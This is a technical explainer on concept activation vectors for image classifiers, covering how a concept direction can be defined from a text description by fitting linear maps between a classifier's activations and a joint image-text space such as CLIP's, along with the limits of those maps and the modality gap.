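# Defining concept directions for vision models from text

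## Concept vectors, and why text might replace example images

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal space that represents an idea a person can name, such as "striped" or "wheel". Researchers use CAVs to test whether an image classifier depends on such an idea, for instance whether its score for "zebra" rises when its internal state moves towards "striped". They usually obtain a CAV from images that show the concept and images that do not. Since 2022, several groups have instead used a written description and a second model that relates images to text.

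An image classifier works in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. A list of *m* numbers is a point, or vector, in a space of *m* dimensions. In a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the last list before the output has 2,048 entries. A final layer converts that list into one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. A single activation seldom means much to a person, but a direction in the space often does, because images that share a property tend to have activations shifted in a similar way. A simple linear classifier can then detect the property.

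### The recipe with example images

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method that most later work follows. The analyst gathers a positive set, such as photographs of striped objects, and a negative set, usually random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the target model (the vision model under study) and records the activations at one chosen layer. A convolutional layer produces a grid of width *w*, height *h* and *c* channels, which the analyst flattens into one vector of *w* × *h* × *c* numbers. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier computes $v \cdot a + b$ for an activation vector $a$, and its boundary is where this sum equals zero. The weight vector $v$ is the concept activation vector (CAV), which is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward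 the side with the positive examples.

The example sets can be small. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. "Arms" mattered more to the class than the other concepts they tried, which agreed with earlier visualisations of dumbbells with an arm attached. A CAV can also be computed without training a classifier. *ConEx* (2026), a method for explaining individual predictions, subtracts the mean of the negative examples from the mean of the positive ones and uses the difference as the CAV, on the grounds that this is more robust to perturbations than a trained classifier.

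Any two sets of images, even random photographs, will yield some weight vector, so obtaining a CAV does not show that it is meaningful. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random negatives, and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent across runs. *α-TCAV* (2026) addresses the same problem in its theory by treating the CAV as a random vector.

Refitting a CAV repeatedly does not help if the positive images show more than the concept. When Kim and colleagues fitted a CAV to pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were all pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear suits and ties. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that CAVs from linear classifiers often separate the two sets with high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. A CAV can therefore score well on held-out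 images and still represent something other than the intended concept.

### The directional derivative

With a CAV in hand, the analyst can measure how a class output responds to it. Write $f(x)$ for the activations that image $x$ produces at the chosen layer, $h_k$ for the rest of the network up to the logit of class $k$, and $v$ for the CAV scaled to length one. The directional derivative is

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v .$$

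The gradient $\nabla h_k$ gives the rate at which the logit changes with each activation, and the dot product sums those rates, weighted by the CAV's components. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with gradient (3, −1) and CAV (0.8, 0.6). The derivative would be 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so a step of 0.1 along the concept would raise the logit by about 0.18. A negative derivative would mean that a small step along the concept lowers the class's logit. The derivative describes only a very small move away from one image's activations, so it may not predict what would happen if the stripes were removed from the photograph entirely.

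Kim and colleagues score a class by the share of its images for which the derivative is positive. They call this the TCAV score, after their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. At the last layer before the output, the logit is a linear function of the activations, so the gradient is the class's row of weights and the derivative is the same for every image. Because the TCAV score uses only the derivative's sign, it can only be 0 or 1 at this layer, and any finer ranking of concepts has to use the derivative's size.

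There is some evidence that TCAV scores track what a network does. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which ones had come to depend on the words. For cabs, accuracy held up without the captions, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the score rose as the training captions became less reliable. The test was small and artificial, but accuracy without captions provided an independent check on the scores, which most uses of CAVs lack.

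### Joint models and zero-shot classification

Using text instead of example images relies on a joint model, which is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that output vectors in the same space, called the joint space. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, and training brings the vectors of matching images and texts closer together.

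"Together" here means a high cosine similarity. For an image vector $u$ and a text vector $t$ it is

$$\cos(u, t) = \frac{u \cdot t}{\|u\| \, \|t\|},$$

the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. Training proceeds in batches of *N* pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case). Each batch gives *N*² combinations of an image with a text, of which *N* are real pairs. The training procedure adjusts both encoders so that the similarity of the real pairs goes up and that of the other *N*² − *N* combinations goes down. At no stage does anyone supply a list of concepts. Whatever the joint space holds about stripes, it holds because captions mention stripes.

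A model of this kind can classify images without labelled examples of the classes, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", embeds the sentences, and assigns an image to the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights the text encoder generates. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) likewise treats prompts as linear probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a property from a vector. So within the joint space, the embedding of the word "stripes" serves the same purpose as the weight vector that Kim and colleagues learned from labelled photographs.

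On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of a thousand object classes, CLIP's text-made classifier reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. A comparison within CLIP's own space is more relevant here, because it compares a vector from text with a vector from examples while keeping everything else equal. On average, the text-made classifier matched one that Radford and colleagues had fitted to four labelled images per class. Depending on the dataset, the number of labelled images per class needed to match it ranged from less than one to an estimated 184, with a median of 5.4. CLIP was weak on satellite images, lymph node tumours and counting objects.

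Their explanation of the good cases also applies to CAVs. A sentence specifies the concept, but a photograph contains many things at once, and a handful of photographs will fit many hypotheses about which one the user had in mind. The pinstriped CEOs are an example. Text saves the user from collecting and labelling images, and it may also specify the concept more precisely, provided that the captions taught the joint model what the words look like.

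### Two models, two spaces

None of this applies directly to an ordinary classifier. The vector for "stripes" lies in the joint space, while the classifier's activations lie in a different space, and Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) state in *LG-CAV* that the vector cannot directly supervise a CAV there. The two spaces often have different numbers of dimensions, which leaves the dot product between their vectors undefined. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) note in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* that CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than those of most of the models they studied. Even if the dimensions matched, the seventeenth number in one model's vector would have no particular relation to the seventeenth in another's, because separate training runs arrange features differently. The same problem affects CLIP's own hidden layers, which are not part of the joint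 space. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studied CAVs at two hidden layers of CLIP's image encoder and still defined the concepts by sets of images.

Both known solutions use probe images, which go through both models and need no concept labels. The first solution fits a linear map, a matrix usually with a constant term, that predicts one model's features for an image from the other's. The map can carry the classifier's activations into the joint space, where they can be compared with the text vector, or it can carry the text vector into the classifier's space, where it serves as a CAV. The second solution fits a direction for one concept at a time. The joint model scores every probe image against the concept's description, and an optimiser searches the classifier's space for a direction whose scores on the same images match as closely as possible. The linear map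 is fitted once and can then be used for any number of concepts. The second approach needs a new fitting for each concept, but requires agreement only on that concept. A CAV that comes from a description by either route is a text-defined direction, as opposed to an example-based CAV.

### How the methods appeared

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) took the first step towards replacing example images with text, but only within CLIP. They wanted to turn existing networks into concept bottleneck models, which predict a class only from the scores of nameable concepts. They project an image's features onto a bank of concept vectors and train a sparse linear predictor on the result. The vectors come either from labelled images, by Kim and colleagues' method, or from CLIP's text encoder. With CLIP's image encoder as the network, the text vectors gave better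 accuracy, with 83.3% against 77.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 60.0% against 52.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Part of the gain may well come from having more, and more relevant, concepts. The image-based bank held 170 general concepts, whereas the text-based banks held 206 and 527, chosen because a knowledge graph linked them to the classes. For their bird and skin-lesion classifiers, which were not CLIP models, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used labelled images, and they warned that CLIP represents specialised concepts such as "blue whitish veils" less reliably.

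In 2023, Moayeri and colleagues removed the restriction to CLIP by using a linear map from the target model into the joint space. They first illustrated this with a ResNet trained on images alone, ranking the ImageNet classes by how similar their mapped features were to the phrase "in a tree". The top classes were ones whose pictures often show something in a tree. This ranking measures how strongly a concept is present in a model's features, not whether the model's predictions depend on it.

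Work in 2024 introduced that second matter. In August, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) reversed the map in *TextCAVs*. They converted a description from CLIP's space into a CAV in the classifier's space, then took the directional derivative as Kim and colleagues had done. They objected that the earlier methods changed how a model reaches its output, when the task was to explain the model as it is. In October, Huang and colleagues published the other solution, a direction that imitates the joint model's scores. They also used such directions to correct the classifiers.

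Later studies have continued to focus on the distinction between what an image shows and what drives a prediction. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, reuse the map of Moayeri and colleagues but object to comparing text with the features of the whole image. For a picture that a classifier labelled "cat", the older method returned "cushions". Their method finds the neurons that contribute to the prediction, generates an image that excites them, and passes that image's features through the map. It returned "whisker spots" for the same picture. Five months later, in May 2026, the same group presented a method that works without generating an image. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, rank candidate phrases by the directional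 derivative of the class logit. On a ResNet-50, their best phrase for each image averaged 0.060 on their main measure, against 0.014 for the method of Moayeri and colleagues. A large part of this lead arises because the main measure is the same derivative they use to choose the phrases.

Other recent work stays within CLIP's own space. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) writes each CLIP image vector as a sum of a few concept vectors. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) takes its concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder after subtracting an average, because image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the joint space (the modality gap). Example-based CAVs remain in use, as *ConEx* shows. An image generator can also produce the example pictures from text, which keeps the rest of the original method. *A Framework for Evaluating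 Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) examines how faithfully such pictures replace real ones, in both the activations they produce and the resulting explanations.

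## Fitting the linear map between the two models

The ranking of classes by "in a tree" and the CAVs of Nicolson and colleagues both depend on a linear map between the target model's activations and the joint space. Errors in the map carry over to any text-defined direction obtained through it.

### The least-squares problem

Suppose the target model is a ResNet-50 and the joint model is CLIP ViT-B/16, the version that Moayeri and colleagues used for their comparisons with text. (A ViT, or vision transformer, cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence.) The analyst passes each unlabelled probe image $x$ through both models and stores two vectors. One is $f(x)$, the 2,048 activations of the ResNet's last layer before the output. The other is $u(x)$, the 512 numbers that CLIP's image encoder outputs. With $N$ such pairs, the analyst looks for the matrix $W$ and the constant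 vector $b$ that predict $u(x)$ from $f(x)$ with the smallest average squared error:

$$W, b = \arg\min_{W,\,b} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| W^\top f(x_i) + b - u(x_i) \right\|^2 .$$

The matrix has 2,048 rows and 512 columns, and $b$ has 512 entries, for a total of 1,049,088 parameters. The problem splits into 512 separate regressions, one per coordinate of the joint space, each with only 2,049 unknowns. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images provide about 625 images per unknown in each regression.

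The text encoder plays no part in this fit and comes in only afterwards, when the analyst compares mapped activations with text.

Moayeri and colleagues allow only affine maps, meaning a matrix plus a constant, because a more flexible function could change the meaning of the features it maps. A neural network with several layers would probably predict CLIP's features more accurately, but it could also create concepts that the target model lacks. For example, a target model might have some activations that respond to round outlines and others that respond to metal, but no direction that separates wheels from everything else. A flexible map could combine the two into a wheel detector. The mapped features would then score high for "wheel", and the analyst would credit the target model with a concept that exists only in the map. An affine map can only add up weighted activations and a constant,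 so any concept score it produces is a linear readout of the target model's activations, as with an example-based CAV. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since an affine map can still respond to something that merely occurs alongside the concept.

### Settings and data

Moayeri and colleagues solve the problem by gradient descent and report that about six epochs, or passes through the training images, are enough. They first rescale each model's features to a variance of 4.5, because some models produce features with so little variance that limited numerical precision degrades the fit. In exact arithmetic, the rescaling would not affect the least-squares solution, because the weights could compensate for the factor. Multiplying a whole space by one factor also leaves its directions unchanged.

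The fit needs less data than the full ImageNet training set. Moayeri and colleagues got about the same accuracy with a random fifth of the training images, roughly 256,000, as with all of them. When they limited the images by class instead, about a third of the thousand classes sufficed. The class result is more encouraging for concept work because the map also held for kinds of object absent from the fit. However, they ran both tests on maps into SimCLR, a ResNet trained on images without labels, and judged them by accuracy on ImageNet classes. Neither test shows how many images a map into CLIP needs to carry concepts such as "striped" or "rusty" correctly.

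In *Zoom-shot*, Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2024) fitted maps between CLIP and five image encoders, using 20% of ImageNet's training images for a single epoch. They found that 1% of the images was enough if they trained for 20 epochs. Both settings involve about 256,000 image presentations, so repetition can make up for scarce data. The kind of image mattered considerably, which is a reason for caution in specialised uses. For their chest X-ray classifier, Nicolson and colleagues fitted the maps on the X-ray training set and used BiomedCLIP, a joint model built for biomedical images, in place of CLIP.

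### R² and retained accuracy

There are two common ways to judge the finished map, and both use images that took no part in the fit. The coefficient of determination, R², is the proportion of the variation in the joint model's features that the map predicts. Pooled over all coordinates, with $\bar{u}$ as the mean feature vector, it is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \| W^\top f(x_i) + b - u(x_i) \|^2}{\sum_i \| u(x_i) - \bar{u} \|^2} .$$

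A map that always predicted the mean would score 0, and a perfect map would score 1.

Retained accuracy measures how well the mapped features still work as inputs to a classifier. The analyst feeds mapped features to the receiving model's classification layer, in place of that model's own features, and measures its accuracy on test images. Moayeri and colleagues call this aligned accuracy. Retained accuracy is aligned accuracy divided by the receiving model's accuracy with its own features. If the receiving model scores 70% with its own features and 63% with mapped ones, the retained accuracy is 90%. For CLIP, the text embeddings of the class names can serve as the classification layer.

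In experiments from 2023, the linear map had an R² above 0.6 for many pairs of models, and higher values when the two models shared an architecture or a training method. Many models also retained most of CLIP's accuracy, although they had been trained only on ImageNet, without captions. This result was surprising at the time, and it is the main reason people expect a text-defined direction to be meaningful in an ordinary classifier.

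Retained accuracy depends on the quality of the source model's features as well as on the faithfulness of the map. For some supervised vision transformers, the receiving model's classification layer was more accurate on the mapped features than on that model's own features. A perfect copy would retain exactly 100% of the accuracy, so a higher figure shows that the mapped features differ from the originals in a way that happens to help classification. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the richer features of those transformers. The test set also favours the source models, because nearly all of them were trained to organise ImageNet images.

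### Measurements with newer models

At least one recent refit is consistent with the R² values from 2023. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, wanted to find varied images for labelling without running a joint model on each one. They fitted Moayeri and colleagues' map from three classifiers into both CLIP and SigLIP. SigLIP is a joint model that learns from each image-text pair separately instead of comparing all pairs in a batch.

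| Classifier and images | Activations | R² into CLIP (512 dimensions) | R² into SigLIP (768 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The ImageNet map has the lowest R² in the CLIP column even though its classifier has the most activations. ImageNet pictures are larger and far more varied than those in the CIFAR sets, which probably makes CLIP's features harder to predict. An R² from one dataset therefore can't be used as the threshold for an acceptable fit on another.

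Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found this accuracy sufficient for measuring the diversity of an image set. Their score, computed from the ten best-matching concepts of every image, agreed closely with an established diversity measure when they used CLIP. A score that pools thousands of images can be accurate despite many mistakes about individual concepts, but a CAV for one concept doesn't benefit from this pooling.

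Most target models in these studies are convolutional networks or transformers trained on ImageNet. Many vision systems now build on much larger encoders, such as Meta's DINO family, which learn from images without labels or captions. Shipard and colleagues included DINOv2, trained on about 142 million images, among their five encoders. By 2025 a linear map from DINOv2 into CLIP's space was ordinary enough to serve as a baseline in *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025). The paper's own method adjusts CLIP so that its similarities between images resemble DINOv2's. This may improve CLIP, but it does not provide a map from an unchanged target model into CLIP's space.

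The evidence is less direct for the newer versions, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) includes large versions of both in a study of stitching, which uses a trained layer to join the lower part of one network to the upper part of another. Like retained accuracy, stitching tests whether one model can use another's features. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares the relationships between words in vision models with those in text encoders. The two largest DINOv3 models it covers were comparable to the base version of CLIP in how often neighbouring words belonged to the same category. The study also trains a linear projection from the vision models into the space of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a text-only encoder. These results make it plausible that linear maps will work for DINOv3, but similarity in word neighbours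 is a different measure from R² and does not replace measuring the map one intends to use.

### Why dimension matters

Mapping from CLIP into other models worked less well than mapping into CLIP. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this mainly to the comparatively small dimension of CLIP's joint space, which gives the regression fewer inputs to predict from. In the ResNet-50 example, the map back has to predict 2,048 activations from 512 numbers. Its outputs can vary in at most 512 dimensions, so it cannot capture any variation in the activations outside those dimensions.

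The results of Abbasishahkoo and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. When the receiving space grew from 512 to 768 dimensions, R² fell from 0.83 to 0.78 for the ResNet-18, which has 512 activations. But it also fell from 0.84 to 0.80 for the DenseNet, even though that model has more activations than either joint space has dimensions. Moayeri and colleagues' results for supervised transformers are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Some of these models have fewer dimensions than CLIP, yet as a group they retained accuracy better than other source models. What a model has learned to distinguish seems to matter too, and CLIP, unlike the others, had not been trained on ImageNet.

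This asymmetry matters for CAVs made by mapping a text embedding into the target model's space. Moayeri and colleagues found this mapping less effective than mapping activations into the joint space, possibly because of CLIP's smaller dimension. Nicolson and colleagues used it anyway because they needed a vector to multiply with the classifier's gradient.

### Training the map on class labels

Least squares fits the map to predict every part of the joint model's features. The affine map can instead be trained directly for classification, which requires labelled images. The analyst computes the cosine similarity between an image's mapped activations and the text embedding of each class name, uses these similarities as logits, and adjusts $W$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct class.

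Moayeri and colleagues compared the two objectives on two ResNet-50s and two vision transformers, using ImageNet labels for the classification objective, and tested the resulting maps on zero-shot classification. The label-trained map was about 5 points more accurate on average on tasks close to ImageNet, such as telling broad groups of its classes apart. It was about 11 points less accurate on unrelated tasks, which included hair colour, textures, colours, shapes and house numbers.

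The averages combine different results for the two kinds of network. For the ResNets, training the map on labels gained 1.5 points on the related tasks and lost 14.7 on the unrelated ones. For the transformers, it gained 8.5 and lost 7.7. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that transformers benefit more because their feature spaces are smaller than CLIP's. Predicting all of CLIP's features from so few inputs is difficult, whereas the label-trained map only has to move images of different classes into separate clusters.

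The label-trained map does worse on unrelated tasks because classification training rewards it for separating classes, such as zebras and horses, but not for keeping information that the class names do not need. That information can include colours and textures, which are typical of the concepts people want to test with CAVs. Plain regression is therefore the better default, even when labels are available and the label-trained map looks more accurate on ImageNet.

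### Maps in both directions

*TextCAVs*, the method of Nicolson and colleagues, fits two affine maps at the same time. Call them $G$, from the target model's space into the joint space, and $H$, from the joint space into the target model's. For one image, write $a$ for the target model's activations and $u$ for the joint model's image embedding, and let $t$ be the embedding of a piece of text. The first part of the loss is the regression error in each direction:

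$$L_{\text{rec}} = \| H(u) - a \|^2 + \| G(a) - u \|^2 .$$

The second part, the cycle loss, penalises any change in a vector that goes into the other space and back:

$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \| H(G(a)) - a \| + \| G(H(u)) - u \| + \| G(H(t)) - t \| .$$

The CAV is $H(t)$, so making one requires only $H$. The other map, $G$, makes the cycle loss possible. For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues fitted both maps on 20% of the training images for 20 epochs.

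The last term, the cycle term, is the only one that involves text. If the analyst fits $H$ to image embeddings alone and then applies it to a sentence, the modality gap puts the input in a region that the fit never covered. A sentence has no activations in the target model, so the regression has no correct value of $H(t)$ to use as a target. The cycle term instead requires that $G$ can recover the sentence's embedding from $H(t)$, so two descriptions with different embeddings cannot map to the same point in the classifier's space.

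But $G$ may be able to recover a text embedding even if $H$ puts it in the wrong place. In the ResNet-50 example, $H$ maps 512 dimensions to 2,048, which leaves plenty of room to store the embedding in a way that $G$ can undo. $H$ could send "stripes" somewhere unrelated to the activations of striped images, and the text term could still be zero. The regression on images ties the result to the target model's features, together with the assumption that a map learned from images also suits text. Nicolson and colleagues give three possible reasons why some irrelevant sentences ranked high for their X-ray classifier: imperfect conversion by $H$, noise in the gradients, and unexpected features in the classifier itself. They left the relative importance of the three to later work.

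Shipard and colleagues had used the same kind of cycle loss some months earlier, with a second term that aligns text more closely with the target model. They have CLIP classify an image against a set of prompts, repeat the classification with mapped vectors, and penalise any difference in the scores. One version compares the target model's activations $a$ with the mapped prompts $H(t)$, so a badly mapped prompt produces wrong scores and raises the loss. Their maps gave higher zero-shot accuracy than those of Moayeri and colleagues on nearly all the models and datasets they tried. *TextCAVs* uses the cycle loss without this second term. Adding it seems a natural improvement, although better zero-shot accuracy would not guarantee better directional derivatives.

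### Connecting a classifier to text without CLIP

All these maps depend on the joint model. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis object that explaining a classifier in CLIP's space amounts in practice to explaining CLIP, and that the map of Moayeri and colleagues ignores the classifier's own output. The first objection is somewhat overstated, because two images with identical activations in the target model get identical mapped features, even if CLIP would represent them differently. But CLIP's features do determine which activations the map weights heavily, so CLIP's blind spots can carry over.

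Their alternative, TextUnlock, uses an encoder trained on text alone and gets its connection to images from the classifier's class names. Training goes as follows. The analyst writes a prompt for each class, such as "an image of a goldfish", and embeds it with the text encoder. A small network takes the classifier's features for an image and outputs a vector in the text encoder's space. Its cosine similarity with the prompt for class $i$ gives a score $s_i$. With $o_i$ as the probability that the original classifier assigns to class $i$, and $K$ classes in total, the loss for the image is

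$$L = - \sum_{i=1}^{K} o_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}} .$$

The loss falls as the new scores get closer to the classifier's own probabilities, including those for its mistakes and low-confidence predictions. Training uses images but no labels, and the classifier and text encoder stay fixed. Afterwards, the analyst can embed any other word and compare its embedding with an image's mapped features.

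Sammani and colleagues applied this to 40 classifiers, and accuracy fell by about 0.2 points on average. A ResNet-50, for example, went from 76.13% to 75.80% on ImageNet. They also compared the concepts that their method and CLIP found in the same images. For three classifiers, the normalised mutual information was between 0.68 and 0.71, on a scale from 0 (no shared information) to 1 (perfect agreement).

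The small network's hidden layers limit its use for CAVs. Because of them, the network lacks the safeguard that Moayeri and colleagues wanted from an affine map, and no single matrix can map a word back into the classifier's space as one fixed direction. The hidden layers do help with accuracy. In the 2025 version of *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, the smallest network tested reached 72.48% with the ResNet-50, compared with 75.80% for the chosen design.

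The second is that training constrains only the class scores. ImageNet has a thousand class names and the text encoder's vectors have only 384 dimensions, so the class-name vectors may span the space. If they do, an image's class scores determine its mapped vector, and therefore its score for every other word. The score for "stripes" is then a fixed weighted sum of the scores for "zebra", "tiger" and the other classes. That sum may fairly summarize what the classifier's output implies about stripes, but it would be weak evidence that the classifier's activations represent stripes separately from the classes that have them.

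The meanings of the added words come from text alone, which causes its own errors. The class "drake", a male duck, was matched with the concepts "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the text encoder associated the word more strongly with the musician than with the bird. "African grey", a parrot, was matched with "Ethiopian" and "Tanzania". Sammani and colleagues point out that such associations made up only about 0.01% of the total class score, became much rarer with a concept list tailored to ImageNet, and also occur in methods based on CLIP.

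### What a good fit can hide

A high R² mostly shows that the map predicts the large, common differences between images. Moayeri and colleagues compared the models' principal components, the directions of greatest variance in each model's features. Within several families of models, including the CLIP models and the supervised ResNets, the leading components matched almost one to one and in nearly the same order. Later components matched less closely. A concept that affects few images, or affects them only slightly, may depend on these later components.

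A rough calculation shows that a rare concept has little effect on the map's R². Suppose the concept appears in a fraction $p$ of the images and shifts the joint embedding by a distance $d$ whenever it does, independently of everything else. It then contributes $p(1-p)d^2$ to the total variance. Even if the shift is so large that $d^2$ equals the total variance, a concept present in one image in a thousand accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance. A map that missed it completely would have an R² of 0.719 instead of 0.720, a difference too small to notice. If the concept is absent from the probe images, as a pacemaker on a chest X-ray would be from most collections of everyday photographs, missing it doesn't lower R² at all.

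Retained accuracy has a similar limitation, since it depends only on whether the correct class still scores highest. A map could lose the difference between a rusty car and a clean one without changing any prediction. The label-trained maps are some evidence that this happens in practice, because they did better on ImageNet-like tasks but lost much of their accuracy on colours, textures and shapes.

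Solving the regression by gradient descent can add to the problem, because gradient descent fits the low-variance directions of the activations last. A run that stops after six epochs may not have fully fitted these directions, even though the overall error has levelled off. Each coordinate has 2,049 unknowns, so an ordinary computer can solve the least-squares problem exactly instead.

A more specific check is to score held-out images against the concept's description using the joint model's own image embeddings, score them again using the mapped activations, and compare the two sets of scores. Enough of the held-out images must show the concept. Poor agreement could mean that the map failed to preserve the concept or that the target model does not represent it in a form a linear map can recover, and this check cannot distinguish between the two.

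## Writing the concept as text and correcting the offset from images

A fitted map accepts any vector in the joint space. To produce a suitable one from words, the analyst next chooses a phrase and corrects its embedding. The correction is needed because text embeddings lie in a different part of the space from image embeddings.

### Templates and averaging

CLIP learned from captions, which are rarely a single word, so users usually insert the concept into a template such as "a photo of a {}". Moayeri and colleagues use seven templates from the original CLIP work, including "a bad photo of the {}", "art of the {}" and "a {} in a video game". They embed the seven completed phrases and average the vectors. Roughly, each embedding combines the concept with a style of picture. Averaging keeps the concept, which all seven phrases share, and partly cancels the styles.

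A template can also clarify an ambiguous word. "Orange" may mean a fruit or a colour, but "a swatch of the color orange" almost certainly means the colour. Moayeri and colleagues used that template for colours, "a photo of something with {} texture" for textures, and "a headshot of a person with {}" for hair.

Contexts such as "in a tree" need an object to complete the phrase, and any particular object would affect the result. To rank classes by "in a tree", Moayeri and colleagues put each of the thousand ImageNet class names into each of the seven templates and added "in a tree" at the end. They averaged all 7,000 embeddings to get the concept vector, so that no single object had much influence. Encoding thousands of short phrases takes only seconds. They got similar results using the word "object" in place of the class names, so the larger average isn't necessary.

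The choice among sensible templates seems to matter little. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which measures a concept's influence by hiding it in images, compared "a photo of", "a photo showing" and "an image of". The rank correlation between the resulting concept scores and reference scores was 0.605 to 0.634 for pictures of faces and 0.306 to 0.311 for everyday scenes. Averaging the three templates gave 0.615 and 0.315. These templates are nearly synonymous, though, so the test does not show how much the scores depend on the wording of the concept itself.

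Long descriptions are less reliable. Moayeri and colleagues found that a single string with several conditions worked poorly for image search, because CLIP's text encoder gives some words more weight than others and often ignores negations. Instead of embedding "a dog on the beach at sunset", they embedded "dog", "on the beach" and "at sunset" separately and searched for images that scored high on all three. The same approach suits CAVs, since separate directions also show which part of the description a class is sensitive to.

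### Where the candidate concepts come from

An analyst who suspects that a classifier depends on a particular concept can write one phrase and test it, but finding an unsuspected dependence requires a list of candidate concepts. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023), a method for finding a classifier's faults through text, uses a language model to generate this list, avoiding the hand-made one that an earlier method needed.

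Nicolson and colleagues did the same for ImageNet. For each class, they asked a language model for the things most commonly seen around it, its visual elements or parts, and its superclasses (the broader categories it belongs to). They removed articles, duplicate plurals and concepts of more than two words. When the text embeddings of a set of concepts had a cosine similarity above 0.9, they kept only the shortest concept, which reduced the number of near-synonyms.

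A list of this kind covers what people usually associate with a class, so it may miss unrelated features that the classifier relies on, such as a watermark that happened to appear on many of its training images. The two-word limit also rules out descriptions like "lying on its side". The list may also include many names of similar things. For "bullfrog", the top-ranked concepts were frogs, toads and turtles, which are sensible but give little information about which colours, textures or surroundings the classifier uses.

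For chest X-rays, Nicolson and colleagues drew 5,000 random sentences from the findings and impression sections of radiologists' reports. These sentences use radiologists' vocabulary and mention things that a general language model might miss, such as tubes and old fractures. But radiologists do not normally mention the letter marker in the corner of the film or the make of the machine, and a classifier could depend on either. A random sample can also miss rare findings. A finding that appears in one of every 10,000 sentences has only about a 40% chance of appearing in a sample of 5,000.

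Many report sentences also describe several things at once. One of the five top-ranked sentences for an enlarged heart also mentioned a metallic prosthesis, so the high derivative could be due to the heart, the prosthesis or both. Another of the five stated that the heart "continues to be" enlarged, which no single image can show.

Ranking a list of phrases against a direction always produces a best match, even when the right concept is missing from the list. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *From Weights to Concepts*, where they labelled directions inside CLIP's image encoder. If the list has no entry for "a red apple", a direction that stands for it may be labelled just "apple" or "red". They therefore describe each direction as a weighted sum of several concepts. An analyst who ranks single phrases doesn't have this safeguard and should treat the top phrase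 as a lead to follow up.

### The modality gap

In CLIP's space, an image is closer to its own caption than to other captions, but still not very close. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 images and their captions and found that the two groups occupied completely separate regions. CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere of radius one, and the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart.

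Each encoder's embeddings occupy only a narrow cone of the available space. Two captions had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, even though most pairs described unrelated scenes. Networks with random weights show the same effect, and every random start produces a different cone, so there is already a gap between the image and text embeddings before training begins. Training then maintains the gap. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the training loss went up. In one model they trained from scratch, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In another, they removed nearly all of the initial gap, and training widened it from 0.04 to 0.75.

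Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to contrastive training itself, because the gap appeared even in a simulation without the other suspected causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including mismatched pairs, insufficient training and biased information in the training data. For CAVs, the cause matters less than whether the gap is a constant offset, which is easy to subtract.

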